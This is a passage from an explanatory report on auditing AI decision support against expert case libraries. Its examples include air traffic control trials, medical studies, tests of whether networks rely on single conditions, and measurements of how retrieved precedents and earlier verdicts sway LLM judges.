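A later European project, MAHALO, tested whether controllers preferred advice modelled on their own habits, advice modelled on the group's habits, or advice from an optimiser that ignored both. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after excluding two others because of faulty data. Each controller met two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation. The lowest level showed only the proposed heading, the middle one added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added text stating the intended separation.

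| Conflict | Advice usually accepted unchanged | Advice with higher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Optimised |
| Italy, B | No clear difference | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, A | Personal | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Personal and group |

Personal advice did not always do better than optimised advice, partly because it was loosely fitted to each controller. The researchers had only six solutions per controller for each conflict, and most controllers' solutions varied. In conflict A in Italy, controllers even rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the advice modelled on them. The optimiser also aimed for about seven miles of separation in Italy but more than ten in Sweden.

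Explanations had no overall effect on how controllers responded. In conflict B in Italy, fuller explanations raised agreement with the group advice but lowered it for the personal and optimised advice. Westin and colleagues think this is because the explanations made it easier for controllers to compare the intended separation with their preferred one. With the fullest explanation in that conflict, controllers whose usual separation was close to the optimiser's target typically left the target unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.6 miles.

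An explanation can thus help a controller notice a difference between solutions without showing which is better. According to CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the EU's summary of the project, explanations should reduce agreement when an algorithm is poor. Lower agreement may therefore be a sign that an explanation worked.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) concludes that AI systems should not aim only to mimic controllers. A system that goes against a controller's preference should be able to explain why its solution is better, and developers should test personalised advice against performance targets. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (2023), by the same team, adds that controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because they did not match their own strategy. A reviewer should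 therefore ask an objecting controller what would go wrong, since a centre can test a claim like "The aircraft will need a second instruction while I'm busy" but not "I wouldn't do it that way".

### When the AI system lacks a fact

Sometimes the expert objects because they know something the AI system does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test for this and applied it to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score uses nine characteristics, including blood pressure and pulse. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a physician can ask about this.

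The test starts from the assumption that physicians use nothing beyond the nine characteristics:

$$H_0:\; Y \perp \hat Y \mid X$$

Here *X* is the nine characteristics, *Ŷ* is the physician's decision, and *Y* is whether the patient had a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. The formula means that among patients with the same characteristics, the physician's decision gives no further information about who will have a bad outcome. The test checks this in four steps.

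1. Pair up patients whose nine characteristics are identical or nearly so.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the two decisions if it lands heads.
3. Count how many decisions now look wrong, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.
4. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did at least as well as the real ones, counting ties as half. If this almost never happened, the physicians probably used other information.

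A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes. Among the 100 closest pairs there were six like this, and in five of them the physicians had admitted the patient who went on to do badly. The probability of doing at least this well by luck, with ties counted as half, is

$$\frac{1}{64}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6}{64}\approx 0.06$$

That is suggestive but not convincing. With 1,000 pairs, the physicians chose correctly in 42 out of 44, which luck can hardly explain.

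Yet the physicians were not better overall. They admitted 99 percent of the patients who had bad outcomes, but sent home only 24 percent of the others. Admitting everyone with a risk score above 1 would have admitted 98 percent of the first group and sent home 33 percent of the second. An algorithm can therefore make fewer mistakes than experts even when they have information it lacks, so good average performance does not justify ignoring a mismatch between its decision and the expert cases.

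The physicians' decisions could affect the outcomes used to test their foresight. Urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome, and admitted patients were more likely to receive it. If a physician admitted one of two identical patients at random and the hospital then treated that patient, the choice could look like foresight. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited in their data, because a different specialist usually chose the treatment and the records included readmissions. But they acknowledge that the test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome, so 42 out of 44 may overstate what the physicians knew.

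The problem is worse in air traffic control, where instructions are supposed to change what happens. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to actions. It studies college advisers who decide which students to help, and tests whether their actions predict students' later results in ways that administrative data cannot explain. Passing this test is necessary for help to be well targeted, but not sufficient. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) extends the original test by looking within groups of cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart. A centre could use this approach to find the kinds of conflict in which controllers have information that the AI system lacks.

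If controllers use unrecorded information, the reviewer should find out what it is before blaming the system's reasoning. For example, a controller may have noticed over the radio that a pilot is slow to respond. The proposed turn might be sensible given the radar data but wrong for that pilot. Developers can add such information to the system's inputs or, if that isn't possible, leave the decision to the controller.

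#### When the missing fact matters

Knowing more does not always change the right decision. Suppose that refusing a turn adds one unit of delay, while accepting a turn that goes wrong adds 20. Refusing is better only if the chance of trouble is above 5 percent. If the AI system estimates 1 percent and the controller's extra knowledge raises this to 3 percent, accepting is still better. If it raises the chance to 10 percent, accepting has an expected delay of 2 units, while refusing adds only 1, so the controller's knowledge saves an expected one unit.

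Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this loss "boundary regret". They prove that its average over everything the expert might report equals the value of consulting the expert. They also compared an AI model with five radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. When a false alarm and a missed condition counted as equally bad, 11 percent of the strongest disagreements between the model and the radiologists had no estimated effect on the best decision. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed condition, the figure was 97 percent. A centre with limited expert time should therefore start with mismatches where a missing fact could change the verdict, rather than those where the expert and the system disagree most.

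### When the departure is an improvement

An AI system may also depart from expert practice because it has found something better. Experts inherit habits from their teachers and rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the lung cancer study, an AI system's plans outscored physicians' plans, but this does not prove they were better, because the score measured agreement with a panel. Outcomes are much stronger evidence than that kind of agreement.

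In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram, according to Lund University. In a large trial, an AI system instead used risk scores to decide whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Earlier screenings would have offered no precedent for using a single reader, so a check based on past practice would have flagged every decision to use one.

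*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
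| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They reveal mistakes that agreement between readers would hide. If the AI system marked a cancer that most radiologists would overlook, a comparison with radiologists' verdicts would count the mark as an error.

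The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in interval cancers. The results met this condition because they were compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial did not establish a reduction, although ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that the method reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm.

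Radiologists still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using AI alongside radiologists rather than on its own. It also doesn't show that a single reader was the right choice for any particular woman. But a hospital that adopts the method should add the trial's results to its library, so that the check no longer classes single reading as unsupported.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

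The Swedish researchers enrolled their first participants in April 2021 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026. In air traffic control, waiting for outcomes may not help, because collisions are so rare.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe a disagreement about safety that outcomes could not settle. They tested an AI system called Falcon on three half-hour simulations from the exams that NATS, the British air traffic control company, gives its trainees. Falcon looks for highly efficient routes and often departs from the techniques that instructors teach. It kept all the aircraft separated, but the instructors graded its safety as unsatisfactory because in several situations safety was "not ensured". The instructors teach controllers to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if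 no further instruction follows.

Three exercises without a loss of separation are only weak evidence in Falcon's favour, because that record is compatible with a loss in as many as 63 percent of such exercises. However, the instructors' objection can be tested. A centre could rerun the exercises, cut off Falcon's instructions at random moments, vary the wind and the pilots' response times, and count how often aircraft came too close. If they rarely did, Falcon's unusual technique would be worth reconsidering.

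Realistic simulations can produce in days outcomes that would take decades to observe. Carvell and colleagues checked theirs by replaying trainees' instructions and comparing the aircraft's paths with those in the training college's simulator. On average, the aircraft were within 0.3 miles of their positions in the college's simulator. This suggests that the simulation reproduces the training exercises well, but it does not show that either simulator predicts real flights.

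A centre can also measure earlier signs of trouble, such as how often a controller has to give a second instruction in a hurry. The emergency-room study similarly used readmission within 30 days. These measures are useful only if linked to the harm that matters. A system that learned to avoid second instructions by leaving aircraft on inefficient routes would look safe but be less useful.

When nothing can be measured, experts have to judge. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by trainees and some by AI systems. The instructors' agreement was 0.64, where 0 means none and 1 means complete, and they were as consistent about the AI systems as about the trainees. In the X-ray study, Shah and colleagues took the majority verdict of the other four radiologists as the right answer. This stops radiologists from marking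 their own work, but a radiologist who alone spots a real condition counts as wrong. A library should therefore label such verdicts as expert opinion and keep them separate from confirmed outcomes.

Refused proposals need particular attention because nobody sees what would have happened if a controller had accepted them. A centre that follows up only approved turns will discover some mistaken approvals but no mistaken refusals, so it should also run a random sample of refused turns through the simulator.

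## Testing whether the check catches bad decisions

A control centre can test its case check on decisions it already knows to be good or bad. It has to keep these decisions out of the case library, because otherwise the check may find the same decision again. The centre should then count the bad decisions the case check flags and the rules miss, the good decisions it flags by mistake, and the decisions for which the library has no comparable case.

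### Catches, false alarms and silence

Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are bad, and the rule checks catch 10 of those. The case check flags 7 of the other 10, along with 8 percent of the 980 good decisions, or about 78. The share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{7}{7+0.08\times 980}=\frac{7}{85.4}\approx 0.08$$

Only about 8 percent of the check's flags are right, although it catches most of the bad decisions that the rules miss and rarely flags a good one. Good decisions are so much more common than bad ones that even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

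The check may still be worth running. In an earlier example, refusing a good turn lost one unit through delay and accepting a bad one lost 20. By that measure, the false alarms lose 78 units and the seven catches save 140. But this assumes that reviewers stay attentive, and someone who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may not look closely at the twelfth flag.

The centre could instead run the check only on close calls, which the written rules don't settle. Suppose there are 106 of these, six of them bad decisions, and the check flags four of the six bad ones and eight of the 100 good ones.

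| | Check everything | Check only close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions caught that the rules missed | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False alarms | 78 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 33% |

Each flag is now four times as likely to be right, but the check misses three more bad decisions. Those three clearly pass the rules, and past cases were mainly meant to catch bad decisions of that kind. False alarms may also be more common among close calls, because experts disagree about them more. If the check flagged 20 of the 100 good close calls, only 17 percent of its flags would be right.

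The centre should report silence separately for good and bad decisions. If the check didn't flag three bad decisions, but the library was silent on two of them, an expert would still see those two, and the check wrongly approved only one. A developer who leaves silent decisions out of the results can make a check look better by limiting it to easy decisions. In the Dutch study of fitness to drive, for example, the a fortiori method's high accuracy applied to only 38 percent of the cases.

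Ten bad decisions are too few for a reliable estimate. Catching seven of them is consistent with a true catch rate of about 35 to 93 percent. A random sample of 100 unflagged decisions would have only about a 30 percent chance of including any of the three bad ones, so reviewing one is of limited help. The centre can plant known bad decisions among the real ones, as Preece and colleagues planted faults in the satellite battery system. It should base some of them on real near misses, because crude mistakes that the rules would catch anyway don't test the case check.

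### How agreement among experts limits the test

Experts will usually have to judge which decisions are bad. If two controllers agree on only 80 percent of turns, a check that copied one of them perfectly would score 80 percent against the other's judgments. A check that scores above 80 percent against one of them may have learned that controller's habits.

Percentages of agreement also look better than they should when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

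$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each person chooses each answer. Suppose two controllers each accept 90 of 100 turns. They both accept 85 and both reject 5, so they agree on 90 percent. Then

$$p_e=0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82\qquad\qquad \kappa=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.44$$

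A program that accepted every turn would also agree with each controller 90 percent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 language models with human experts who had judged pairs of chatbot answers. On one widely used test, the models' raw agreement with the experts was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the raw figures left out pairs that the experts had called a tie. Two of the models gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, yet strongly favoured answers in one position, so consistent verdicts can still be biased.

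Kappa is hard to interpret when bad decisions are rare. If two reviewers each flag 2 of 100 decisions, with no overlap, they agree on 96 percent but their kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of AI programs that write software, reports a kappa of 0.85 between one AI judge and human reviewers for one kind of violation, but values just below zero for two rare kinds. A centre with few bad decisions learns more from counting the bad decisions its check catches and the good ones it wrongly flags.

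#### A fair target

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) recommends comparing a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measures agreement between experts by scoring each of three experts against the median of the other two. For ratings of written summaries, average agreement ranged from 0.42 on relevance to 0.75 on consistency, on a scale similar to kappa. A check that scored 0.45 would be about as good as an expert on relevance but much worse on consistency.

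A check can agree with experts more than they agree with each other without being better than they are. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), two AI judges had average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 with the experts, who reached 0.48 among themselves. A judge can do this by always giving the most typical answer, because two experts with different quirks disagree more with each other than either does with that answer.

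The measured agreement also depends on the reference chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an AI judge that agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority only 51 percent. Agreement between AI models is no substitute for agreement with experts. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other on questions where two human annotators, one of them not an expert, reached 0.17. A centre that asked a second model to confirm its check could be reassured by agreement on questions that people can't settle.

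Experts may disagree most where mistakes are most dangerous. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to the psychiatrists' clinical approaches. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Averaging their ratings would produce a standard that none of them holds. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't establish how common such disagreement is. A centre that finds it should score its check against each expert separately and count a decision as clearly bad only if all of them reject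 it.

### Test pairs that differ in one fact

A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. Steging, Renooij and Verheij demonstrate this in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), using a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A valid claim must meet six conditions, including one about age and sex and one about distance and type of patient. The researchers trained neural networks on 2,400 invented claims, and even the simplest network was right about 99 percent of the time on similar claims.

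The researchers then tested the network on claims that met all the conditions except possibly one. It was right 50 percent of the time when only the distance condition could fail, which is no better than guessing, and 52 percent of the time when only the age condition could fail. The ordinary test had not revealed these weaknesses because its invalid claims failed about four conditions on average, so the network could reject them without learning all six.

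Training on invalid claims that failed exactly one condition raised accuracy on both special tests to about 86 percent. With 50,000 such training claims, accuracy rose to at least 97 percent. In a second experiment, on Dutch compensation law, a network trained on 500 cases was 98 percent accurate overall. But when the harm could not be attributed to the person and every other condition was met, the network still ordered the person to pay in 87.5 percent of those cases.

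Steging and colleagues turn this into a method with three steps.

1. Measure the system's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use experts' knowledge to write test cases that isolate one condition at a time.
3. Compare the system's answers on these cases with the correct ones.

For a case check, the second step is to write pairs of proposals that differ in one fact. With the four example cases, the check should approve a turn at (7, 12, 6) but refer the same turn to an expert if the sector has 20 aircraft instead of 12. A check whose library did not record traffic would fail this pair. Some pairs should differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as the flight number, to test whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't.

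Researchers can test language models in the same way. For *JPO* (2026), legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 criminal cases. A model trained with the paper's method changed its output as the law required in 83 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning and 43 percent without further training.

Published test cases can end up in a model's training data. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) reduce this problem by generating new puzzles about witnesses who accuse each other of lying. A centre could similarly change the numbers in its pairs before each test.

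A model may also name a precedent without relying on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) kept the facts of legal cases the same but had models apply an unrelated law or legal category instead of the original one. Seven models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 percent of answers, but changed their verdicts in only 30 to 77 percent of the European human rights and US Supreme Court cases. Some of the unchanged verdicts were reasonable, because two laws can lead to the same result. Changing the decision recorded in a precedent would test more directly whether a model relies on it.

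### How past cases influence a language model

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (November 2026), Yao, Chen and colleagues made this change in requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. They paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb and Apple, as short lists of criteria, and wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese language model, decided each request four times without seeing any past cases. They kept the 65 requests that it approved one to three times as close calls.

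In one request, the hot water in an Airbnb rental runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. For each request, Yao and colleagues wrote near-copies that the policy clearly settles. For example, a guest with no hot water for an entire winter stay should get a refund, but a guest whose shower head sprays a little sideways should not. The model then saw the policy, the original request and three near-copies that shared the same correct decision. The near-copies were all labelled "approve", all labelled "deny" or all unlabelled.

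| Recorded decisions | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All "deny" | 6.4% | 32.1% |

The table shows the share of decisions in which DeepSeek approved the original request. The label effect, *L*, is the change in this share when the recorded decisions switch from "deny" to "approve", averaged over the two columns. The facts contrast, *F*, is the change when facts that call for approval replace facts that call for denial, with no recorded decisions shown.

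$$L=\frac{(40.0-6.4)+(76.7-32.1)}{2}=39.1\qquad\qquad F=34.6-58.5\approx-24$$

Switching the recorded decisions changed DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 points, although the request and the policy stayed the same. Some of that change could be reasonable for a company that follows its precedents. If the company had refunded the guest with the sideways shower head, the guest who ran out of hot water would have a stronger claim. But the instructions told the model to apply the written criteria, and under those criteria the recorded decisions should not have determined the outcome.

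The facts contrast is negative, which means seeing stronger claims made DeepSeek less generous. It approved the hot water request in all six attempts after seeing the unlabelled weak claims and in none after seeing the unlabelled strong ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that the strong claims may help the model notice what the request lacks, or may raise its standard for approval. Their results don't distinguish these explanations. Neither set should have mattered under a fortiori reasoning, because a strong claim that deserves approval doesn't settle whether a weaker one does, and a weak claim that deserves denial doesn't settle whether a stronger one does.

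#### Differences between models

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with three Claude and three GPT models, and with a second set of near-copies. Near-copies in the original set often depended on a different criterion from the request, while those in the second set changed only the facts relevant to the disputed criterion. The table gives each effect in percentage points, in brackets if its 95 percent interval includes zero.

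| Model | *L*, original set | *L*, same criterion | *F*, original set | *F*, same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
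| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The labels had no detectable positive effect on Opus and Sol, the largest Claude and GPT models, and Sol moved slightly against the labels in the second set. The researchers had chosen requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, so stronger models may have found many of them easy. But that can't fully explain the result, because unlabelled facts moved Opus and Sol by about 40 points in the second set. An average can also be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the second set, "approve" labels raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

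Instructions reduced the label effect in DeepSeek but did not eliminate it. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the correct decision reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions reduced the effect to 29.1 points.

The label effect was strongest for the closest matches, which are the ones a search is supposed to find. When the researchers showed DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell to 6.3 points, and the interval included zero.

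#### When accurate records make decisions worse

In another experiment, a keyword search chose three cases from a store of 780 near-copies. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. When the store contained no near-copies of the request itself, the shift was still 15.6 points.

Even accurate labels did not always help. Three people who hadn't written the materials judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone and agreed on a clear answer for 39. Showing the models retrieved cases with accurate labels, rather than no cases, lowered agreement with these human answers by 19.7 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Without cases, Sol had matched the human answers in 94.9 percent of decisions, so it had little room to improve.

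The policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests, so the human answers are agreed judgments, and another group might have answered differently. The stored cases were also invented, and each fell clearly on one side of the policy. Real records would include other borderline cases, which might be more useful precedents. Chen and Zhang found that binding precedents usually worked better than rules, but they used real decisions and measured success by the group's own practice.

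#### An audit for a case library

Yao and colleagues' procedure can be adapted to audit a language model that compares AI proposals with expert cases.

1. **Find close calls.** Have the model judge many proposals repeatedly without past cases, and keep those that it approves 25 to 75 percent of the time. Four attempts are too few. In 34 further attempts without cases, 41 of the 65 requests fell outside that range.
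2. **Write near-copies.** For each close call, write some cases that experts would clearly accept and some that they would clearly reject. Have experts confirm them.
3. **Change one part at a time.** Show the same near-copies with "accept" labels, with "reject" labels and without labels, and calculate *L* and *F*.
4. **Test the real search.** Let the search tool choose cases from a copy of the library, reverse the recorded decisions in that copy, and count how many verdicts change.

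The centre should also compare the model's verdicts with experts' answers, both with and without past cases. If *L* is large, a wrong record can easily cause a wrong verdict, so the centre needs to check its stored decisions carefully. If *F* is large, hiding the decisions will not make the cases neutral. If past cases reduce agreement with experts, it is safer to use the model only to extract the facts and have a fixed program compare them. Models from the same family gave very different results, so the centre should repeat the audit whenever it changes models.

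### Earlier verdicts can anchor an AI judge

A model can also be swayed by an earlier verdict on the same item. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they told the model that the text was a revision and gave it a supposed previous score, which they had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4.

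Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they also saw an earlier score and an attempt number than when they saw only the text and the scoring guide. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. Some of the effect may be due to the attempt number rather than the earlier score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, check marketing messages that people had already classified. It corrected 21.6 percent of another program's mistakes when it couldn't see the wrong labels, but only 11.3 percent when it could. Seeing a wrong label also made it switch to that label on 10.2 percent of the messages it classified correctly on its own.

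Warning GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier verdict prevented the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, but did not reduce the effect when it scored a summary. Asking it to reason step by step did not reliably help in either task. The most direct safeguard is not to show it the earlier verdict.

Earlier verdicts on other items can have a smaller effect. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers earlier in a conversation shifted later judgments by about five percentage points on average across 12 models. The shift was roughly twice as large when the model was uncertain about an item. A centre should therefore start a new conversation for each proposal.

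A case check needs the experts' recorded decisions to reach a verdict, so it can't hide them completely. But it can determine which cases are comparable before revealing what the experts decided. The people who label decisions as good or bad for a test also shouldn't see which ones the check flagged.

### Comparison with live expert assessment

Expert instructors can also watch an AI system at work and judge it directly. Carvell and colleagues adapted the simulator exams from a five-month course for British trainee controllers into a three-step assessment for AI systems. UK regulations set the course's requirements. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, they decided which skills an AI system could reasonably demonstrate. They left out radio communication and human factors, such as attitude to training.

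1. The system controls traffic in three half-hour exercises that, like the trainees' exams, stay hidden beforehand.
2. An instructor watches each exercise, grades four skills on a four-point scale and explains the grades in a written report.
3. A separate certified assessor considers the reports together and grades each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Small, isolated errors are unlikely to cause a fail, but the system must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

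Falcon and Hawk both took the exams in January 2025. Falcon looks for efficient routes, and Hawk follows rules based on expert interviews and training materials. Hawk took the exams again in August after its developers revised it.

| Skill | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
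| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The written reports helped Hawk's developers improve it. For instance, after assessors noted that its plans seemed short-term, the developers made it identify conflicts earlier. If the August test used the same three exercises, some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

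Hawk never lost separation, but the assessor's comments list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. A program that only measured the distance between aircraft would have approved all seven. A case check might have flagged some of them, but it would have needed comparable cases and enough information about what could go wrong next.

Instructors can also see how a system's decisions fit together. Each of five turns might resemble one that controllers have accepted, while the five together leave a sector disorganised. But three exercises cover only 90 minutes of traffic, and instructors can't repeat the assessment after every software update. A case library can cover years of work, and a centre can rerun the check overnight.

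Live assessment is especially useful when a system has learned from the same experts as the library. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, which chooses from a list of strategies based on controllers' reasoning. Before giving an instruction, Mallard simulates each plan with changes in wind, slow pilot responses and a loss of radio contact. Agreement with past cases would be weak evidence that Mallard is safe, because its strategies come from similar expertise. Its developers plan to assess it in the same simulator, using measures based on the requirements for human controllers.

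A centre can test the case check by running it on recordings of live assessments. It can then count how many of the instructors' objections the check also raises, and how many instructions the check flags that the instructors considered sound. Seven objections are too few to estimate the catch rate reliably, but the college also records its human trainees, whose mistakes could provide many more.
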